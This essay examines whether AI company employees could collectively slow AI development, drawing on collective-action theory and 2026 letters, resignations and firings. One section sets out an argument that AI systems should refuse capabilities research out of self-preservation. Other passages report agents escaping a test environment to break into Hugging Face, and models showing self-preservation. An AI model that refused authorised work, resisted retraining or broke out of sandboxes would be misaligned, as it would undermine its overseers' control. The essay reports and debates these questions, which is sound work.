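A shelter might not protect anyone from a superintelligence. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody accepts that rich people could outlast most disasters but makes an exception for this one, because there would be no world to come back to. A bunker also depends on people outside it for spare parts and repairs. A. Nobody also claims that the AI would hunt down every last person, since even one survivor would pose some tiny risk to it. That claim is too confident, because it assumes the AI would try to eliminate this risk completely, and an AI with other aims might not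 search for survivors. But if it covered the land with machines or took most of the sunlight, as in Yudkowsky's example, people underground would still die, only later than everyone else.

A shelter would be more useful against a weaker AI that caused great damage for some weeks before people shut it down. Suppose p is 10% and a shelter would save its owner in one in twenty of these catastrophes. Owning one would then lower the owner's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. That may be worth $10,000 to someone who can afford it, but nearly all of the danger remains.

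### A place at the winning company

Someone who gives up on shelters might still hope that a job at the leading AI company would keep them safe. Sutskever's bunker was supposed to protect OpenAI's core scientists, and employees might also learn of trouble early or have some influence over what the AI does.

Some people who fear loss of control think that working at an AI company wouldn't protect even its chief executive. They think the future depends almost entirely on which engineering problem people solve first, how to build a superintelligence or how to build one that is safe and wants what people want. If people solve only the first, everybody dies, including the head of OpenAI. If they solve the second in time, everybody gets a wonderful life, and the head of OpenAI gets one that is hardly any better. Power and money would then matter only beforehand, for influencing which problem is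 solved first. On this account, the people speeding up the race have misjudged their own interests rather than acted as villains, and it should be possible to reason with them.

The first half of the argument is strong, because an AI that kills everyone has no reason to spare its makers. The second half assumes that a safe AI would be good to everybody. Critics answer that an AI might do exactly what its designers intend, and that what one group considers a utopia can be terrible for another. A chief executive who keeps control of an obedient superintelligence could become more powerful than any ruler in history. The small committee in the happier ending of *AI 2027* is in roughly this position, and if its members wanted power, they were not mistaken about their own interests.

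This matters while nobody knows whether people can control a superintelligence. A chief executive who thinks control is likely may see a large prize and an acceptable risk. Trying to frighten that person by describing how powerful the AI would be could make the prize look larger. But the same critics do not conclude that everyone should race. People who could never agree on a utopia can agree that they would rather keep the present world than all die overnight, and that might be enough for them to support a ban.

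Ordinary employees have much less to hope for than the chief executive. An AI that can do research can replace the researchers, so employees would lose their bargaining power around the time their company won. They would then depend on the gratitude of whoever gave the AI its orders, and although rulers have often rewarded early supporters, they have also purged them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer's company has a 25% chance of finishing first. If it does, there is a 40% chance that its leaders keep control and share power with almost nobody, and in that case a 10% chance that they look after this engineer better than they look after outsiders. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the job protects the engineer. If p is 10%, there is also a 10% chance of an outcome in which the job is no help at all. But one engineer's work probably adds far less than a percentage point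 to p, so even a 1% chance of protection could give a selfish person a reason to join.

### The hope of living longer

For an older or sick person, the best selfish argument for haste is that they will probably die within a few decades anyway, and a superintelligence might find a cure. About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will eventually die of the disease without it.

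His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

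(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also falls for people who care less about the distant future. Applying the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses later to the first model lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%. It rises to about 72% if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. All of these figures are far above the 10% that many people would consider reckless.

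Instead of never launching, people could wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's later models allow for this, and for most starting risks the best delay in them is less than ten years. In these models, an early launch is best if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Never launching is best if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

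He expects progress to be fastest once researchers have the finished system and can test it, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires a developer that is able to stop at the most valuable moment of the race, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

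The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten more years of research would reduce that to 2%. One person can expect to live another 10 years and another can expect 60, each with a constant yearly risk of death, as in Bostrom's model. If the launch happens today, either has an 80% chance of reaching the long life. If it happens in ten years, the chance falls to 36% for the first person, who will probably die while waiting, and rises to 83% for the second. Out of self-interest, the first would therefore prefer to launch today and the second would prefer to wait. Bostrom concludes that people who are poor or unhappy also have a selfish reason to hurry, since they have less to lose.

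One of Hotz's readers reasoned similarly when he said that old age would kill him if AI did not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The paper concludes that better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because such people may respond by launching sooner.

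The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an example of it. He is 58, so he has more to gain from early medicine than most people alive, but he is worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. Another critic compared the 97% threshold to a deal that kills 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live longer. The two gambles are equally good for a purely selfish person who does not know which group they will be in. They differ for anyone who cares whether humanity survives, which Bostrom's model leaves out because it counts only the lifespans of people who already exist.

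Bostrom defends this limit as deliberate. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, and he denied that his first model makes a 97% risk acceptable. He acknowledged that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, but said that concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry. Supporters added that a pause would harm billions of living people by delaying new medicines.

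Medical progress could weaken the case for launching AGI soon. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years even without AGI. Most people alive would then have time to wait, and it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be very low.

His argument is about when superintelligence should arrive, not whether any particular person should help build it. If the medicine reached everyone, an ageing engineer would benefit without having worked on it. The selfish reason to join would be only that one person's work might bring the launch forward by days or minutes.

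## What one refusal changes and how many would be enough

If one engineer's work brings superintelligence forward by only days or minutes, it adds very little to the danger. So an engineer can believe everything Hotz says about money and still have a selfish reason to take the job.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 10,000 people work on the most capable systems and together add 5 percentage points to p. Each gains $300,000 by taking the job and values their own life at $10 million, so they would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. If all contribute equally, one person's joining adds five in a million to p, an expected loss to that person of $50. If everyone joins, each bears the full 5 percentage points, an expected loss of $500,000.

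| | Nobody else joins | Everyone else joins |
|---|---|---|
| **I join** | +$299,950 | −$200,000 |
| **I refuse** | $0 | −$499,950 |

This is another large-scale prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be $200,000 better off if nobody joined, but each person is $299,950 better off joining. An engineer who values her partner and three children as highly as herself would count the loss from her joining as $250 instead of $50, which hardly changes her incentive.

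The $50 leaves out nearly everyone who would die. A five-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 40,000 expected deaths for each person who joins. "Expected" means an average over many such gambles. One extra employee will almost certainly make no difference, but has a tiny chance of deciding whether everyone dies. An engineer who refuses gives up about $300,000 to prevent 40,000 expected deaths, or roughly $7.50 per death.

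Someone who hopes that AI will cure diseases can weigh the lives it would save against the lives it puts at risk. If the same 10,000 employees brought forward by one year a medicine that prevented all of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths, each employee would save about 6,200 lives. To match the 40,000, they would have to bring it forward by about six and a half years. That is a lot to expect from medicine, but for someone who thinks the staff add half a percentage point to p instead of five, about eight months would be enough.

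If the original numbers are right, anyone who would pay more than $7.50 to save a stranger should refuse the job. Most people would pay more than that, so most of those who join presumably reject at least one of the numbers. Many of them say somebody else would take the job if they turned it down.

### Who might pay for everyone

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued against the assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. He cited the philosopher David Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow they share. Two neighbours can agree to do it, because each can see that the work will stop if he doesn't do his part. A thousand can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

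Olson divided groups into three types. A "latent" group, such as 10,000 employees, is so large that nobody notices whether one member contributes. Olson thought such a group would get nothing without selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributed. An "intermediate" group, such as the heads of the leading AI companies, is small enough that members notice one another, and it may succeed or fail. A "privileged" group has at least one member who gains so much from the common good that they would provide it alone if they had to.

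A very rich person might seem able to play this part. Paying all 10,000 employees $300,000 each to stay away would cost $3 billion and lower p by 5 points. Even on purely selfish grounds, that is worth the money to anyone who values their own life at more than $60 billion. Someone with $200 billion would spend 1.5% of it to avoid a 5% risk of death. Everyone else would benefit without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

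The purchase would probably fail in practice. The companies could hire replacements with the salaries they saved, and employees who knew that a billionaire needed their agreement could hold out for more money. Several billionaires might also wait for one another to pay. Olson admitted that a privileged group could fail in this way, although he doubted that all its members would keep making the same mistake forever.

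Many of the people rich enough to pay also own large parts of the AI companies. Suppose a founder could remove all 5 points by cancelling the whole project alone, but would lose $5 billion in shares by doing so. A selfish founder would cancel it only if they valued their own life at more than $100 billion. The founder's decision matters far more than an engineer's, but the founder would also lose far more money.

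Ordinary shareholders are a latent group too. Olson observed that they have the legal power to dismiss the managers of a large corporation but rarely use it, because each would bear the trouble of a campaign and receive a tiny fraction of the benefit. An investor who wanted an AI company to slow down would have the same problem.

AI researchers have some advantages over shareholders. Olson (2008) notes in the dictionary entry *collective action* that highly trained people usually organise before others do, and that doctors and lawyers had strong associations before most workers had unions. Their associations can offer members things like certification and referrals. People also care about more than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the wish for others' good opinion among the motives that help a group cooperate, but also lists the fear of being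 a "sucker" whose sacrifice benefits those who made none. An engineer who gives up $300,000 and watches a colleague take over her project might well feel like a sucker.

### "Someone else will do it"

If other people replace a share s of a refuser's contribution, the refusal prevents only a share 1 − s of the harm that person would have done.

| Replacement | s | Expected deaths one refusal prevents | Cost to the refuser per death |
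|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40,000 | $7.50 |
| Partial | 0.9 | 4,000 | $75 |
| Nearly full | 0.99 | 400 | $750 |
| Full | 1 | 0 | No sum is enough |

If someone else would fully replace a person who refuses, refusing spares that person from complicity but saves nobody. Anything less than full replacement leaves a fairly strong reason to refuse, at least on these numbers. To excuse joining, someone who cares about strangers has to show that another engineer would do almost exactly the same work at almost the same time, not just that the company would probably find one.

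The effect of a refusal also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the company hires from a rival AI company, the rival now has a vacancy, and the field is still one engineer short. The shortage ends only when someone joins who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, such as an engineer working at a bank.

People with scarce skills take longer to replace. If an engineer would have stayed for four years and the company can fill her post in two months, it loses about 4% of her work. If a researcher with rare knowledge would have stayed just as long and the company needs 18 months to find or train a replacement, it loses about 38% of his work, which was probably worth more than hers.

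Hotz's readers argued on frontpage about how many departures would be enough. One, who works for a large technology company, said a laboratory like Google DeepMind would not shut if 10% of its staff left. Another asked about 20%, 50%, 90% and 100%. A third reader thought it depended on which 10% left, and guessed that losing a fifth of the key talent might stall a project for years. But he or she added that the people at the top tend to be more complicit. That fits the example of the founder, since the people who are hardest to replace usually own the most shares.

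The question about 50% and 100% exposes a weakness in the objection. A company can easily replace the first person who leaves, but the five-thousandth would be much harder to replace, because replacing the others would have used up the supply of qualified applicants. So s falls as refusals increase. "Someone else will do it" may be true of each employee without being true of all of them together. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Russell Hardin calls this kind of mistake a fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of each member must be true of the group, or the reverse.

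But shortages also raise pay. If half the staff left, the company might offer the rest $600,000, and each further person who refused would give up more money. Olson found the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that restrict output to raise prices. The higher price gives firms outside the cartel a reason to produce more, so a cartel often needs every firm to take part. A lobbying group can tolerate members who do nothing, since they don't undo the others' work. A walkout is like a lobbying group if the people who stay carry on as before, but like a cartel if they work harder for the higher pay or if a rival company expands.

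Replacement could even make things worse. Opponents of quitting argue that the people who leave are mostly the ones who worry about safety, and that the company will replace them with people who are slightly less able and much less worried. After enough departures, they say, nobody inside would report problems or press for a pause. This is a good argument for someone whose work lowers p, but a weaker one for someone who makes models more capable and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues. Even safety work can speed up the race, because companies can sell a model that follows instructions reliably. A person who leaves can also spend the same effort campaigning from outside, where a former employee may have more influence than a current one.

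### How one refusal can lead to others

People's decisions also depend on what others do, which we have ignored so far. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person sees the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter mostly wrote about riots, but he also applied the model to strikes. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, so he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones. An AI researcher on a work visa probably has a higher threshold than a citizen with several million dollars in the bank.

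In Granovetter's main example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone and breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. He then raises the threshold of 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

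The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the proportion who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have acted by now, the proportion acting in the next period is the proportion with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody who is still waiting has seen enough people act.

Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 people out of 100. The result then depends on how much the thresholds vary. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stops at about 4 people, but with 13 it continues until nearly everyone has joined. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the second group has a few more people with low thresholds, enough to keep the process going past the point where it would have stopped. A survey of employees' average willingness to walk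 out would therefore be little help in predicting whether a walkout would spread.

Real groups are probably less fragile than the example of the square suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. If somebody with a threshold of 2 sometimes acts after seeing only one person act, the missing link no longer matters much.

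The model also assumes that people can see what others have done. An employee who quits out of fear of AI but quietly cites family reasons adds nothing to the count. In the simplest version, nobody who joins drops out, but people in a long walkout may go back to work when their savings run low.

### How many it takes to stop a project

The number of refusals that starts a cascade can be very different from the number that stops a project. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and can carry on until 300 leave. Ten will leave whatever the others do, ten more will follow once those ten have gone, and so on up to 250. The remaining 750 would each leave only after at least 400 others had gone. Ten people are enough to start this cascade, but it ends at 250 and the project survives. If organisers could persuade another 150 people to leave at once, the total would reach 400, which would stop the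 project even before the others began to follow.

A large training run could also stop without any cascade. If only 20 people know how to keep it going, the company might be unable to continue it after they left, even if the other 980 employees stayed.

A threshold can change the value of one refusal. In the example with 10,000 employees, suppose that all 5 points disappear if at least 3,000 refuse and that nothing changes if fewer do. One person's refusal then matters only if exactly 2,999 others refuse. Someone who thinks every number from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so refusing is worth $50 to them, as before. Someone who expects one of 200 equally likely numbers around 2,999 has a 1 in 200 chance, so refusing is worth $2,500. That is still far less than $300,000, but refusing also prevents 2 million expected deaths. People who expect the count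 to be close to the threshold therefore have a much stronger moral reason to refuse, but only a slightly stronger selfish one.

If there is no stopping point and each refusal removes the same small amount of risk, a large enough group can still gain by acting together. Each refuser gives up $300,000 and gets back $50 for every person who refuses, so a group needs more than 6,000 members for all of them to be better off than if nobody had refused. The other 4,000 or so would benefit even more, because they would keep their pay. Hardin points out that such a group can't punish free riders by giving up the effort, because that would harm its own members too.

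### How automation weakens the staff

A walkout can slow a company only to the extent that the company depends on its staff. In a simple model, research output is proportional to labour raised to the power *a*, with computing power and everything else held constant. A 1% fall in staff then lowers output by about *a*%. If 30% of staff leave, output falls to 0.7<sup>*a*</sup> times its previous level.

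| a | Output lost if 30% leave | Share who must leave to halve output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 97% |

When a is 0.2, about 66% of the staff would have to leave to do as much damage as 30% leaving would do when a is 0.6.

Automation doesn't necessarily make each employee less valuable. If AI quadruples a company's output while *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, losing one more employee costs about a third more output than before, but that loss is a much smaller share of the total. Employees might therefore get large pay rises while losing their power to stop the project. The formula treats all staff as interchangeable. If AI does everything except a few tasks that only certain people can do, those people could still stop the work.

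AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had submitted 49 code changes in two days, all written entirely by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon said that he no longer wrote any code either. According to VibeCodeHQ, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer there ships eight times as much code per quarter as engineers did between 2021 and 2025.

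None of these figures gives a value for a. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed, and that the share depends on whether one counts small throwaway scripts. An engineer who spends the day deciding what to build and checking the result may be as necessary as one who types the code. Progress also does not increase eightfold just because the amount of code does.

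Research is more relevant here. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude does not lead the other three quarters or so, which suggests that a large walkout would still hurt. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that the company's best models let them produce roughly four times as much.

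Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It added that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The same problems may affect the March poll. METR also warned that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, so staff may lose much of their power well before a company can do without them.

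Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people. When it can, *a* will be close to zero, and mainly the people who control the computers will be able to stop a project.

### Pledges that take effect only if enough people sign

People who would refuse with others but not alone can promise to act only if enough others promise too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies this idea to seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each signer would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each company signed. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. N and K would be chosen after a survey of what researchers would accept.

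A website would show how many people at each company had signed, without naming the companies or the people. Employees could then see support growing before anyone had taken a large risk. Olson thought such publicity could make individual contributions more noticeable, but he knew of no group that had achieved much with it beyond better information.

Olson also had a more basic objection to conditional pledges. People who expect enough others to sign expect to get the benefit anyway, so they have no selfish reason to sign unless their signature decides whether the pledge takes effect. Requiring everyone to sign would make each signature decisive, but it would also let anyone demand a bribe for signing, and if many people tried this, the agreement would probably collapse.

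How serious the objection is depends on what happens to those who don't sign. Suppose that 3,000 refusals among the same 10,000 employees would stop the project and end everybody's pay. If fewer than 2,999 others sign, a signer loses nothing. If exactly 2,999 others sign, one more signature ends the project and leaves the signer $200,000 better off than if everyone had carried on. If 3,000 or more others sign, the project and the pay end either way. Signing is therefore never the worse choice, provided that employers don't punish signers.

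Now suppose the project continues with fewer people and the 7,000 who did not sign keep their jobs. A selfish employee who expects 3,000 others to sign would rather not sign, so Olson's objection applies in full. A pledge also becomes less attractive to sign as automation makes it easier for a company to continue without the people who leave.

The proposal's rule for N is another weak point, because nothing happens at the other six companies if one has fewer than N signers. Chinese researchers may risk more than their jobs, and the proposal's author asks whether Western researchers would still take part if the rule left Chinese companies out. But leaving out a company only a few months behind makes a long pause much less useful. One reader estimated that xAI and other developers outside the leading group were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year's pause would also need xAI's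 staff.

Signers would risk a lot even if the pause were short. In the United States, people on the common H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The website would also have to verify signers' employers, and the author knows of no way to check a work email address without some risk of exposing the signer. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed a public statement on pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but signing it did not commit them to stop work.

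*What if AI safety employees unionised* (2026) proposes a contract with a different trigger, under which employees would resign together if their company crossed certain red lines. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the employer only how many had signed. Software could do part of the third party's job. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, contacts a lawyer only after a set number of people have named the same person.

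Choosing the red lines would be hard. Staff won't give up millions of dollars in shares over a minor breach, and if the line marks something catastrophic, they may resign too late. A company could also look for ways to keep improving its models without technically crossing the line. Staff also lose their leverage once they resign, because they can no longer threaten to leave.

An ordinary strike has different problems. American law lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike over unfair labour practices. Unions can't normally bargain over business strategy, and supervisors can't join them. One reader replied that union contracts already deal with many of the difficulties through strike funds, severance pay, immigration clauses and rules that let shares vest during a strike.

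These are selective incentives in Olson's sense. If a fund covered 80% of what refusers gave up, each would lose $60,000 instead of $300,000. The number who would have to refuse together for all of them to gain would fall from just over 6,000 to just over 1,200. The fund would need about $290 million for a group of that size, far less than the $3 billion it would take to buy out everyone. But the fund would still have to raise the money from people who could leave the giving to others.

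### Asking AI systems to refuse

If AI systems do a growing share of the research, their refusal could matter too. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, the researcher David Manheim addresses part of his argument to future AI systems, in case they prove more willing than people to stop. He thinks they should refuse any research on more advanced AI that is not overwhelmingly about safety.

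Manheim's appeal to AI systems' self-interest resembles Hotz's appeal to engineers. A model that helps build its successor is building a replacement rather than improving itself, and the company will probably discard the old model once the new one is ready. The company will also try to give the successor the goals the company wants, which may differ from the old model's. Even an AI that would welcome humans losing control has no guarantee that it, or anything it values, would gain that control. Manheim expects unrestrained competition to be almost as bad for AI systems as for people.

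This argument works only on a model that cares about its own survival or has other long-term aims. Manheim says current systems have shown signs of self-preservation, but he thinks they are not independent enough for his argument to persuade them. He expects that to change, because directing research requires much the same awareness of goals and incentives that an AI would need to see why it might refuse.

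Collective refusal would be easier for copies of one model than for human staff. If the model had a settled disposition to refuse, thousands of copies would probably refuse together, without needing a union or a first person to take the risk. Models from different companies would still have to coordinate, and Manheim doubts that they could. They may have the same local incentives as people and be rewarded for work that endangers everyone.

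Companies also have far more power over models than over employees. Manheim concedes that a company can retrain a model until it stops refusing, or punish refusal during training. It could also go back to an earlier model that does the work. The company would then recover nearly all the work lost to the refusal, much faster than by hiring replacements.

A model that decides for itself when to disobey its developer is also harder to control, and loss of control is the danger Manheim wants to avoid. Open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage because people can see it and respond. But refusal only delays the work if the developer can always overrule it, and if the developer can't, people have already lost some control over the AI.

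## What AI company employees have done

Employees of technology companies have published letters, threatened to leave together and resigned one at a time. Their two clearest successes came before 2026, and neither campaign aimed to slow AI development.

### Project Maven and Altman's return

In 2018 Google was helping the American defence department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. Google's parent company had about 85,000 staff, so fewer than one in twenty signed. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

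The protest very probably caused this decision, because Google had defended the project until then. But the military carried on without Google, much as people who say "someone else will do it" would have predicted. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of it. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

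The same problem arose when Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff at both companies accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were describing a stag hunt, in which each company would hold out if it were sure the other would too. But if a company would take the contract even after its rival had firmly refused, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the letter gives that company no reason to hold out.

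OpenAI's employees acted together much faster in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday, and within four days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Altman returned, most of the old board left, and more business-minded members replaced them. The letter was not the only cause, since Microsoft and other investors had also pressed for his return, but it is hard to see how the board could have run the company after nine in ten employees had threatened to leave.

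The staff used this power to restore a chief executive, and they risked unusually little by making the threat. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so signers did not face unemployment. Many also hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal in danger. A walkout to slow AI would require people to act against their financial interests, probably for months. If the staff had carried out the 2023 threat, the same researchers would only have moved to Microsoft and continued the same work there.

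### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better ones.

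The signers wanted the means to slow down, but their letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, with 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 for every other employer, and at least ten of those worked at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon. So xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of the seven companies in the May proposal for a conditional walkout, supplied eight signers at most. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Google's parent company employs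 well over 150,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI, so the share of relevant staff who signed is hard to work out.

Signing carried little risk for most people. Dario Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers, withheld their names. Some signers wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

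The petition suggests that people at rival companies would accept a slower pace if everyone slowed down, which is what players in a stag hunt need to know about each other. It is poor evidence of rebellion, because an employer helped to write it. The signers said that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing alone, but they promised nothing themselves, so we can't tell from the petition what they would do if a rival kept going.

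It is also unclear how much the letter changed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter. However, Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies announced a pause in some evaluations when they disclosed that their models had broken out. The companies might well have taken these steps without the letter. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in September, but he had already signed the letter in July, so his call is weak evidence that the staff persuaded him.

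*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The number of executives on the list gives this suspicion some support. But any limit the companies favoured would raise the same suspicion, including a good one.

### Three people who left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his work made models more capable. He wrote in his resignation posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*).

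Coxon urged his colleagues to ask themselves whether they should keep working quietly because the race was happening anyway, or call for different conditions. He did not tell them to quit. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. He thought many people at OpenAI stayed because they had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but stayed because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

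According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. His willingness to give up the Anthropic shares is evidence that his fear is sincere, but it doesn't make the fear more accurate. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later.

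Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, who agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Neither man resigned with Coxon. Fortune (2026) counted his departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023, and said it differed from the others partly because colleagues still in their jobs supported him publicly.

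Coxon's former colleague Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, the independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had planned to explain himself at some point and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. This resembles one step in Granovetter's cascade, although Coxon's resignation influenced only what Benton published, since Benton had already quit.

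David Robinson left OpenAI in early October. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error and that this method was no longer safe. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

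OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. The decision suggests that the people who run such tests can sometimes stop a launch from the inside. It came before Robinson's essay, so the essay did not cause it.

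### Three people OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust its work depends on (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

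The researchers' account is quite different. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

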